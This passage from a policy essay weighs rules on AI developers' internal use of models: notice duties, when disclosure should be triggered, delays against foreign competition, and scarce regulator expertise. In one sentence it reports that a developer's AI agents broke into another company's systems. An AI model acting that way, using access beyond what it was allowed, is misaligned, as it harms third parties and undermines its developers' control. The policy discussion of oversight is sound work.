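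A company's self-interest provides some protection. OpenAI paused a major training run though no law required it to, but it did so after its agents had broken into another company's systems. A developer has less reason to prevent harm that falls on others, and Kwon and Casper argue that competition discourages companies from spending enough time and money on security.

The shortage of expert officials is a better argument, but it applies mainly to detailed assessments, since reading a short notice takes little expertise. Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry about scarce expertise and burdens on innovation, yet even the lightest regime they describe would require large developers to disclose how they assess and monitor high-stakes internal use.

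The argument about foreign competition depends on how long a duty delays the work. A notice that lets training start at once should make almost no difference, while a two-week wait before staff can use each important internal model might matter in a close race. If a legislature considered that wait too long, it could let staff start using the model as soon as the company had filed its assessment.

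A legislature could also keep release as the only trigger but require the developer to report at that point how it had used the model internally, what incidents had occurred and which other models had helped build it. Developers would have to keep records from the start, but the rule would not delay their research. However, the authority would not learn about problems until release, and it would get no report on a model that the developer never released.
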